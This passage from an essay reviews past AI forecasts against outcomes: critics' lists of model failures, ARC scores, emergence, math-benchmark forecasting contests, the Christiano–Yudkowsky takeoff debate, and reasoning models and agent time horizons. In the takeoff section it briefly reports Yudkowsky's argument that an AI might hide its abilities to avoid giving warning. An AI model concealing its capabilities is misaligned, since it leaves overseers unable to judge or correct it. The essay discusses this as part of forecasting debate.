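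GPT-3 did better, and people who tried the old prompts on it reported mostly sensible answers. Marcus and Davis (2020) responded in *GPT-3, Bloviator* with examples of new failures. In one, the model wrote that a character died after drinking cranberry juice with a spoonful of grape juice in it. In another, it suggested sawing a door in half to get a table into a room.

In 2022 Scott Alexander gave both sets of prompts to a later version of GPT-3 for Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*. It got between five and seven of the nine GPT-2 prompts right, depending on how strict the marking is, and 4.5 of the six GPT-3 prompts. Alexander attributed the improvement to size, but the test did not isolate the effect of size, because the later version was probably InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained further on people's ratings of its answers. In a reply quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Marcus accepted that correct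 answers had become more likely but denied that the underlying problem had gone away. Alexander had already granted that the problem might remain, but he objected that none of Marcus's examples tested for it, since each failure disappeared within a year or two.

Alexander also bet a reader that image generators would soon handle complicated scenes. He expected DALL-E 3 to manage this by being larger "but otherwise basically no different". DALL-E 3 fell short. The images that won him the bet in 2025 came from a generator built into a language model, so he was right about the date but only partly right about the method.

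Marcus went further in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), writing that scaling might already be reaching its limits because larger models were barely improving in truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He also pointed to a contest in the dungeon game NetHack, in which a program of hand-written rules had outscored the best deep-learning entry by three to one. A year later GPT-4, a larger model with further training on human feedback, was clearly better at truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. Marcus has since told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to human-level AI. That was its broader argument, but its suggestion that the slowdown had already begun was premature.

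Marcus made his most precise forecast in May 2022, when he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet. Marcus named five things AI would not be able to do in 2029, including reliably answering questions about a novel and working as a cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. He would lose if AI could do three of them.

LeCun had backed deep networks early, but he did not believe in learning from text alone. On a podcast in January 2022, he said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that pushing a table also moves the object on it, because no text explains this. Fourteen months later, GPT-4 answered such questions easily. The fact may seldom appear in print, but a model can infer it from many sentences about tables, trays and carts.

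In 2023 LeCun gave a mathematical argument. If a model has a probability e of going wrong at each token, an answer of n tokens is entirely right with probability

(1 − e)^n

If e is 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens almost never is. But the formula assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake. Reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length, often backtrack after making an error. LeCun's other examples have held up better. He noted that a teenager learns to drive in about twenty hours, and he expected machines to need models of the world learned from video before they could do the same.

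| Named by | Inability | First overcome | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, January 2020 | Adding up a few objects | 2020, GPT-3 | Mainly size |
| Marcus and Davis, August 2020 | Getting a wide table into a room | By 2022, later GPT-3 | Further training |
| LeCun, January 2022 | Knowing that objects move with a table | By 2023, GPT-4 | Size and further training |
| LeCun, 2023 | Long answers in which errors don't build up | 2024, OpenAI's o1 | Different training |
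| Marcus, March 2022 | Reliably not inventing facts | Still stands | |
| Marcus, May 2022 | Cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen | Still stands | |
| LeCun, 2022 | Learning to drive in about twenty hours | Still stands | |

### Chollet's ARC tests

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, thought that lists of mistakes and ordinary benchmarks shared a weakness, because a developer with enough training data can make a system good at any known task. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, and in 2019 he published a test of it called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC).

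Each task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, with the same hidden rule turning the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow, or to continue a line until it hits a wall. The solver gets one more starting grid and has to draw the result exactly. The tasks need only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. The organisers keep the test tasks secret, so memorising published ones doesn't help much.

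GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC in 2020, when the best contest entry, a hand-built search program, solved about 20%. GPT-4o still scored only 5% in 2024. In June of that year, Chollet argued that larger language models would not solve ARC and were a distraction from the search for human-level AI. He expected a program search to solve it, with a neural network proposing candidate rules and the system testing them.

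In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on ARC, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained it partly on ARC's public tasks, as the rules allowed. Chollet called the result a breakthrough and guessed that o3 was searching through possible lines of reasoning, much as he had proposed. OpenAI's researchers described o3 as a language model with more reinforcement learning.

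With GPT-4.5, released two months later, OpenAI tried to improve performance mainly by making the model larger, so its result helps separate the effect of size from that of training. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists it as a base model, which answers without extended reasoning. It scored about 10%. Chollet was therefore right that size alone would not be enough, although the system that succeeded was still a language model.

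He had also predicted that o3 would score under 30% on a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, and the released o3 scored about 3%. But that version stayed difficult for only about a year. GPT-5.2 reached 52.9% in December 2025, according to AI Stats, and by June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 89.2%. Much smaller systems reached similar scores. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry in that year's contest, whose programs must run offline, scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% a year earlier.

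ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the grids with small games that come without instructions. A player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. The test also compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people need. Its makers expected people to need fewer actions even when an AI could finish the games.

| ARC version | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
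| 1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| 1 | Mid-2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| 1 | December 2024 | o3, early version | 87.5% |
| 1 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% |
| 2 | April 2025 | o3, as released | 3% |
| 2 | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 52.9% |
| 2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |
| 3 | Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| 3 | 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 7.8% |
| 3 | 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 3 | 2 September 2026 | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
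| 3 | 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

People soon lost their lead on ARC-AGI-3. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

Part of the rise from 7.8% to 99.95% in eight weeks came from a change in test conditions. GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7% under the standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% when it could also keep its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a similar effect on GPT-5.6, whose score rose to 38.3%. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepted such settings as fair if every customer can use them and developers report them. Still, 62.7% was eight times July's 7.8%, so the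 models themselves had improved a great deal.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, had warned at the launch that a perfect score would not prove human-level AI, and it repeated the warning in September. The games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most of what people do. The caution is reasonable, but it means no ARC result so far could have settled whether Chollet's wider view of language models was right.

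### Whether abilities appear suddenly

ARC scores stayed near zero for years and then rose sharply, and scores on other tests have followed the same pattern as models grew. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extending the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. For instance, GPT-3's smaller versions almost always failed at three-digit addition, but the score jumped at around 13 billion parameters.

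Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the choice of metric. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability p. If the test gives credit only for the whole answer, the score is p⁵. As p climbs steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, the score rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two strict metrics.

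This explains many of the jumps, but they still matter, because one wrong digit makes a sum wrong. Branwen had offered another explanation in *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, that the loss curve may look smooth because it averages thousands of small breakthroughs on separate skills. A 2024 study by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues gave this some support. It found that models did no better than chance on some tasks until their loss fell below a certain level, even under smoother metrics.

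Some jumps are nonetheless predictable. Before GPT-4 was finished, OpenAI forecast its success rate on a set of programming problems using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a task and used the results to predict when larger models would learn to do it, in some cases for models trained with up to four times the computation. This range is short, because developers often increase computation tenfold or more between generations. For most abilities, a forecaster who could predict the loss curve perfectly would still have had to guess when the ability would appear.

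### Whether later systems vindicate the critics

Today's best systems differ from GPT-3 in more than size. They are trained with reinforcement learning, run programs, and can try several approaches before answering. You On AI quotes Marcus as arguing that such additions have "accidentally vindicated neurosymbolic AI", the combination of neural networks and explicit symbols that he had long recommended.

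Some of the evidence supports him. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra invented a compact notation for the state of each game, and when it could run code, it wrote its own maze solvers and planners. The surrounding software can matter as much as the model. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, although this was on the public games, which developers can study in advance.

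In 2020 Marcus had also asked for a system that would maintain, update and reason over internal models of the things and events around it, and Astra's notes resemble such a model. But the network produced the symbols itself, after more training, and OpenAI's engineers did not write the rules of the games into it. Sutton can cite the same evidence, since he had predicted that search and learning would win. Chollet has the better claim to have been right, because he said in advance that a network would have to guide a search, although it is still disputed how much o3 worked that way. LeCun's preferred replacement, a model of the world learned mostly from video, played no part in these results.

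Those who believed in making models larger were also partly wrong. The sceptical 2021 blog post *larger language models may disappoint you* predicted that larger models would sound better at abstract reasoning but that little would come of it. GPT-4.5's ARC score fits that prediction fairly well for models that were only made larger, though the prediction was badly wrong about language models in general within three years.

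### The scores

| Forecast | Style | Timing error | Was the mechanism right? | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton, 2019: general methods using more computation win | Trend and paradigm extrapolation | No date | Yes, so far | Poor |
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020: loss falls as a power law | Trend extrapolation | No date | Largely, but they misjudged the best mix of size and data | Good |
| Branwen, 2020: larger networks gain new abilities | Paradigm extrapolation | No date | Yes up to GPT-4, then only with new training | Moderate |
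| Marcus, January 2020: GPT-2's failures call for other approaches | New-paradigm argument | No date | No, for most of the failures he listed | Moderate |
| LeCun, January 2022: text alone never teaches that objects move with a table | New-paradigm argument | No date, but wrong within 14 months | No | Good |
| Marcus, March 2022: scaling may already be reaching its limits | Limits argument | At least 1 year | Partly | Poor |
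| Marcus, May 2022: AI fails at least three of five tasks in 2029 | Limits argument | Open | Open | Good |
| Alexander, 2022: image generators handle complicated scenes by 2025 | Paradigm extrapolation | Correct as an upper limit | Partly | Good |
| LeCun, 2023: errors build up in long answers | New-paradigm argument | No date | No, since models can correct themselves | Moderate |
| Chollet, June 2024: larger language models will not solve ARC | New-paradigm argument | No date | Right about size, doubtful about language models | Good |
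| Chollet, December 2024: o3 scores under 30% on ARC-AGI-2 | Limits argument | About zero | Yes | Good |
| ARC Prize, 2026: people stay ahead in efficient use of actions | Limits argument | No date, but wrong within six months | No | Good |

The people who bet on larger models were more accurate about the everyday blunders than the critics, who kept having to find new examples. Chollet was more accurate about ARC than anyone who expected size alone to be enough. A forecaster in 2020 who predicted only that language models would keep improving, by whatever training worked, would have been more accurate than both, but would not have said which abilities would come next or when.

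## Forecasts of AI in mathematics

The best numerical record of AI forecasting is in mathematics. A contest answer is either right or wrong, the tests stayed fixed for years, and from 2021 several groups gave probabilities for how well AI would do on them. Most of these groups expected much slower progress than occurred.

### The 2021 contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four tests, two of which he had helped create. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced one of the tests, MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects such as law, US history and computer science. Guessing earns about 25%, GPT-3 scored 44%, and the expert level is about 90%.

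The other test was MATH, which contains 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions. A program has to produce the exact answer rather than choose from a list. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues gave several university students 20 of the problems each. One who disliked mathematics got 40% right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. The best language model got 6.9% on the full test.

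Hendrycks and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to reach 40% accuracy. In their results, GPT-2's accuracy rose from 5.4% with 0.1 billion parameters to 6.9% with 1.5 billion, or about 1.28 points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, gaining the remaining 33.1 points would take 33.1 / 1.28 ≈ 26 more tenfold increases, which gives about 10³⁵ parameters. Nobody could build such a model, so they concluded from the trend that enlarging current models would fail and that mathematics would need new algorithms.

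The contest's forecasters worked through Hypermind, a forecasting platform. For each test they gave a probability distribution for the best score on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025, and Hypermind paid them according to how accurate their distributions turned out to be. These were their central forecasts for the first year:

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
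| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.6% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising pictures altered to fool a network | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Cotra recounted in 2023 that the forecasters had thought a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. Chinchilla passed their MMLU forecast even sooner. By March 2022 it had scored 67.6%, and Hoffmann and colleagues noted that this was above the contest's forecast of 63.4% for June 2023.

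Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution could be, so the forecasters may have looked more certain than they were. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, for a forecast without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that the best MATH score would exceed 50% even by 2026. AI researchers seem to have done no better. Steinhardt had found the contest's forecast of 52% for 2025 surprisingly high. His student Alexander Wei predicted 30% for July 2025 and thought everyone else was too optimistic, as Wei recalled in a post quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*.

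### How the score reached 50%

The record came from Google's Minerva. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, started with PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, and trained it further on mathematical web pages and scientific papers. Their results show how much each change contributed:

- PaLM, without the extra training, scored 8.8%
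- Minerva, giving one answer to each problem, scored 33.6%
- Minerva, answering each problem 64 times and submitting its most common answer, scored 50.3%

Voting works because there are many ways to get a problem wrong but usually only one right answer. If a model reaches the right answer in 30 of 100 attempts and each of seven different wrong answers in 10, the right answer wins the vote even though most attempts were wrong.

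The trend line that Hendrycks and colleagues drew predicted the effect of model size fairly well. It implies about 10% for a model as large as PaLM, close to the actual 8.8%, though the models were trained differently. They were wrong to expect that other improvements would be hard to find. Minerva used the same basic kind of network but was trained on better-chosen text. There was already evidence for this kind of improvement in their own paper, where extra mathematical training let a small model match one 130 times larger.

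Google released the Minerva result on 30 June 2022, the day the first forecasts came due. The published record until then was 6.9%, so if the paper had appeared a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The forecast for 2025 is a fairer test because one paper's release date matters less. The forecasters expected 52% by June 2025, and Minerva scored within two points of that three years early. By the start of 2025 the best score was 94.8%, according to the Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021).

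Extrapolating from the jump would also have produced a wrong forecast. The score had risen 43 points in a year, and another 43 would have brought it to 94% by June 2023, but it reached 69.6%.

Steinhardt did much better in the second year. In July 2022 he published his own probability distributions for June 2023 scores on MATH and MMLU. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reported that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. He had extrapolated the current paradigm by listing ways to improve existing models and estimating how much each would add. Most of those improvements happened, though he forgot that larger models would also train on more data. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters again put too little probability on a high MMLU score. Their median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt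 had already calculated that combining the strengths of Minerva and Chinchilla would give 74.2%.

### Gradual or abrupt progress

While the contest was running, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky were arguing about whether trends could predict AI's progress all the way to very powerful systems. Christiano argued for gradual progress, as Hanson had in the earlier debate, but unlike Hanson, he did not expect copies of human brains to come first. He forecast that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. A four-year doubling would still be a drastic acceleration, since output currently doubles about every 25 years, but it would give people some warning.

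His main reason was that a slightly worse version of a useful technology usually comes first and is already useful. AI that is mediocre at improving AI should therefore come before AI that is great at it. In reply to Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees, he argued that evolution did not select chimpanzees for science or technology, so small changes could bring large gains in those abilities. AI companies, by contrast, are already working hard on whatever makes their products useful.

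Yudkowsky replied that even if a smooth curve exists, people may not know in advance what to plot. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with an AI whose IQ triples every year. When its IQ goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper. When it goes from 66 to 200, the AI transforms society, although the growth rate hasn't changed. Yudkowsky also doubted that economic output would give a warning, because regulators might keep capable AI out of the economy and an AI might hide its abilities. He expected the underlying progress to be abrupt too, as it was when the Wright brothers built the first aeroplane that could fly.

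Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that most measured trends would continue for a while, which made it hard to find a near-term test. Christiano offered to bet on quantities such as revenue from machine translation. Yudkowsky cared more about what AI could do than about what it earned, and he thought revenue might stay ordinary until shortly before a catastrophe. According to Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, they also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but found no clear disagreement that would be settled in time. In the comments, Yudkowsky named some events that seemed more likely under Christiano's view, including $10 trillion spent on training a single model. Christiano didn't expect such spending before the dangerous period either.

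### The bet on the olympiad

Yudkowsky and Christiano settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad for their forecasts. It is a yearly contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. In November 2021 Yudkowsky learned that the Metaculus forecast was about an 8% chance of AI winning gold by 2025, and he replied that his own was at least 16%. Christiano looked up past problems and medal thresholds and estimated 8%. He also gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025.

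In July 2024 two specialised Google DeepMind systems solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for silver. People had first translated the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours. A year later OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved every problem except the sixth with general language models that worked in ordinary language. The models kept to the students' time limit and used no tools or internet access. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reports that both scored 35 out of 42, just enough for gold.

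The terms of the bet were slightly unclear, because Yudkowsky referred to the capability existing by the end of 2025 and Christiano referred to an AI built before the contest. But a commenter on Christiano's post reports that Christiano confirmed the result when a public betting market on the question paid out.

For an event that happened, the Brier score of a single forecast is (1 − p)². Christiano's was 0.92² ≈ 0.85 and Yudkowsky's was 0.84² ≈ 0.71, both much worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. Christiano's forecast on the hardest problem had an excellent score of 0.04² ≈ 0.002, but Yudkowsky gave no probability for that problem.

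The gold medal favours Yudkowsky by two to one, because his forecast of 16% was twice Christiano's 8%. A reader who had trusted Christiano three times as much as Yudkowsky should still trust him 1.5 times as much. If no AI had won gold, the evidence would have favoured Christiano by only 0.92 / 0.84 ≈ 1.1 to one. Christiano had also said in advance that a gold would raise his probability of a very fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. That multiplies the odds by 2.3, so he regarded a gold as real but limited evidence.

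The event is even weaker evidence about whether progress is gradual. Christiano pointed out beforehand that there was almost no trend to extrapolate, and that companies had invested little in theorem proving, so even his view allowed sudden gains there. Another commenter thought that most people who worked in deep learning would have given a probability above 16%, so a believer in smooth progress could easily have given the higher number. Luck in the choice of problems also mattered, and Christiano might have won if the fifth problem had been slightly harder. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than any it had solved.

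### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute put the same question to a much larger group of 169 people. Roughly half were experts on subjects such as AI and pandemics, and the rest were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting short-term events. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how they first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with fellow experts or fellow superforecasters, and finally joined mixed groups and tried to persuade each other. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments.

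By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probability each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
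| QuALITY score (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

A Brier score is fair only for the olympiad forecast. The other rows concern results that nobody had singled out beforehand, and even a good forecaster will sometimes assign a low probability to whatever result turns up. On the olympiad, the superforecasters scored 0.95 and the experts 0.84, about the same as Christiano. Anonymous traders did better. A commenter on Christiano's post recalled betting the public market down from 58% to 40% soon after it opened in early 2022, and even 40% scores 0.36. So few people had traded by then that this may have been luck.

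The experts had an advantage on MATH, because more of them seem to have known about Minerva. In the first stage, the superforecasters put only a 5% chance on a score above 55% in 2024. Minerva had already reached 50.3% around the time they answered. They raised their forecasts considerably after discussion, but the experts still expected a higher score, with a median of 80%.

Both groups expected green hydrogen to be cheaper by 2024 than it was, and far more carbon dioxide to be captured from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The experts did better on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions.

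### Problems that nobody had solved

AI systems scored 28 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024 by solving four problems, and 35 in 2025 by solving five. In July 2026, several systems scored a perfect 42, as Cotra reported in Planned Obsolescence. She had named the hardest 2026 problem as a cautious example of what AI would solve that year. A straight line through the first two scores would have predicted the third, even though specialised systems earned the first and general language models the second. But two scores are a weak basis for a trend, and the olympiad can't measure progress beyond a perfect score.

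FrontierMath, a test run by the research group Epoch AI, consists of unpublished problems written by mathematicians, many at research level. When it appeared in November 2024, the leading models solved under 2% of them. A month later, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for the end of 2025 was nonetheless about right.

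These problems all have known answers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the mathematician Michael Rubinstein also confirmed it with separate computer checks.

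Dated forecasts of such results are rare. Simon and Newell forecast that a computer would prove an important theorem by 1967, but they didn't name a problem. A more exact Metaculus question, listed beside *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023), asked when an AI "operating independently" would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, and have the solution published in a peer-reviewed journal. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge described guiding Claude's approach until near the end, so the proof would probably not count as independent.

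Forecasters could not have predicted that the Riemann hypothesis would be proved in November 2026 by extrapolating AI's ability, because nobody knows how much ability an unsolved problem requires. Before the proof appeared, it was still possible that the hypothesis had a short proof that people had overlooked, or that it was false. Armstrong and Sotala had chosen it as their example of progress that depends on insight for much the same reason. A forecaster who saw perfect olympiad scores in July 2026 could reasonably have expected AI to settle some famous open problems soon, but could not have said which ones.

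The proof also does not settle the argument between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Claude is a language model, so the proof did not require a replacement for deep learning. Judging whether the result was a jump would require a measure of mathematical difficulty, which neither man had proposed.

### Whether extrapolation caused the underestimates

Some forecasting errors did come from extrapolating. Hendrycks and colleagues extrapolated the effect of model size without accounting for better training, and anyone who relied on their figure of 10³⁵ parameters would have expected MATH to remain difficult for decades. The Hypermind forecasters expected the score to rise from 6.9% to 52% in four years, much faster than model size alone could explain, but they were still too cautious. They had almost no past scores on MATH to extrapolate from, but they could have looked at other tests. On LAMBADA, an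 earlier language test, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of publication, which should have made a similar rise on MATH seem possible.

Forecasters made other errors by refusing to extrapolate. In the 2022 tournament, both the experts and the superforecasters predicted that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost between $100 million and $180 million. Cotra expected the cost to pass $1 billion by 2025 if spending kept growing. A commenter on her post noted that the experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after talking with the superforecasters, so persuasion seems to have moved them further from the trend. Epoch AI attributes some errors in forecasts for 2025 to people not extending existing trends.

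Across all 38 questions in the tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple program that extended each question's past trend. The median of all their forecasts was more accurate than most individuals, but it did not beat the program either. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen, so this result doesn't prove that the program would have won on AI alone. For olympiad gold, the program had no useful trend to extend in 2022.

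### The scores

| Forecast | Style | Timing error or Brier score | Was the mechanism right? | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021: 40% on MATH needs new algorithms | New-paradigm argument | No date | Right about size, but better training and voting were enough | Moderate |
| Hypermind, 2021: 52% on MATH in June 2025 | Guess | About −3 years | None stated | Good |
| Hypermind, 2021: 63.4% on MMLU in June 2023 | Guess | At least −1 year | None stated | Good |
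| Wei, 2021: 30% on MATH in July 2025 | Guess | At least −3 years | None stated | Good |
| Christiano, 2021: 8% for olympiad gold by 2025 | Guess | Brier 0.85 | None stated | Good |
| Christiano, 2021: 4% for the hardest problem by 2025 | Guess | Brier 0.002 | None stated | Good |
| Yudkowsky, 2021: 16% for olympiad gold by 2025 | Guess | Brier 0.71 | None stated | Good |
| Christiano: output doubles in four years before it doubles in one | Trend-based argument against jumps | Open | Open | Good |
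| Yudkowsky: very powerful AI arrives abruptly | Jump argument | Open | Open | Poor |
| Steinhardt, 2022: MATH and MMLU in June 2023 | Paradigm extrapolation | About zero | Mostly | Good |
| Superforecasters, 2022: 2.3% for olympiad gold by 2025 | Guess | Brier 0.95 | None stated | Good |
| Experts, 2022: 8.6% for olympiad gold by 2025 | Guess | Brier 0.84 | None stated | Good |

Steinhardt's forecasts were the most accurate of those made for the benchmarks, but they were made less than a year ahead, while the Hypermind forecast for 2025 was made nearly four years ahead. The olympiad ranking should be read with similar caution, because someone who overestimated AI on every question would have come first. Christiano's two forecasts have an average score of 0.42, which is still worse than the score for saying 50% both times.

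## Reasoning models and AI agents, 2024–2026

The language models that won olympiad gold in 2025 were reasoning models. The reinforcement learning used to train them also improved AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or code editor. Some forecasters extrapolated from recent progress and expected agents to take over programming and then AI research within a few years. Others thought the method lacked something essential, or that reliable agents were a decade away.

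### How reasoning models work

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, whereas an ordinary language model starts its answer immediately. This working often runs to thousands of words that the user never sees, and it lets the model try an approach, correct a mistake and start again. Developers can therefore get better answers to hard problems by using more computation for longer working, without making the model larger.

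The training needs problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums with a known result or code that has to pass a test. The Chinese company DeepSeek described one method in January 2025, when it released its model R1. The model makes several attempts at a problem and earns a reward r of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. The training program then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

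advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

If one attempt in four is right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training makes the steps of the right attempt more likely and those of the others less likely, and nobody has to write down what good reasoning looks like. If all four attempts are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so developers need problems that the model solves only sometimes.

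DeepSeek tried this on a model that had only learned to predict text. Its score on AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 71%. The method is limited by its need for a checker, since no program can quickly determine, for example, whether a research topic was worth choosing.

### The slowdown of late 2024

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, had levelled off. In December he told a conference that pre-training would end because "we have but one internet". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already responded to claims of a slowdown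 by saying "there is no wall".

Both men were partly right. Orion came out in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, the model that did poorly on ARC. A year later, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) offered a very uncertain guess that no leading company had yet trained a model with substantially more computation than GPT-4.5. But OpenAI had announced o3 within weeks of the slowdown reports, and capabilities kept rising. Pre-training had stopped growing at its old pace, but those who inferred that progress would stop too were wrong.

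Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, gave a better account of the method. In March 2025 he argued that four sources of progress would keep working until 2028: pre-training, reinforcement learning, more computation per answer, and better software around the model. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he reports that all four have kept working so far, but that his figures for a continued trend were too low.

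### METR's time horizon

Models master most benchmarks within a year or two, which makes it hard to track progress over a longer period. To address this, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, timed skilled people on software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI agents (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*). A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. It measures difficulty, not how long the AI works, and agents usually finish several times faster than people.

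To find the horizon, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures. In a simple form, the chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that what models can do with 50% success now, they can do with 80% success about two doublings later. The 80% horizon is therefore about a quarter of the 50% horizon, which makes β equal to 1. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes, so the formula gives it

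- a 20% chance on a task of 7 hours 20 minutes
- a 50% chance on a task of 110 minutes
- an 80% chance on a task of 27 minutes
- a 99% chance on a task of about one minute

The last figure is only what the curve implies, because METR would need many more very short tasks to measure such high reliability.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* offers a simple explanation of why agents succeed less often on longer tasks. If an agent has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, its success rate is 2^(−t/h), where t is the length of the task and h is the agent's horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time. LeCun made the same argument about errors building up over the tokens of a long answer, and concluded that language models were doomed. But the horizon grows as the error rate falls, and developers have kept lowering the error rate.

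The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the times are how long the tasks take someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and agents do worse on messier work. On tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and gave mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model has an even chance on each two-hour task.

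The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) allowed for errors in the human task times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) refitted METR's data and found a model that predicted success better than the standard curve.

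### One extrapolation from 2025

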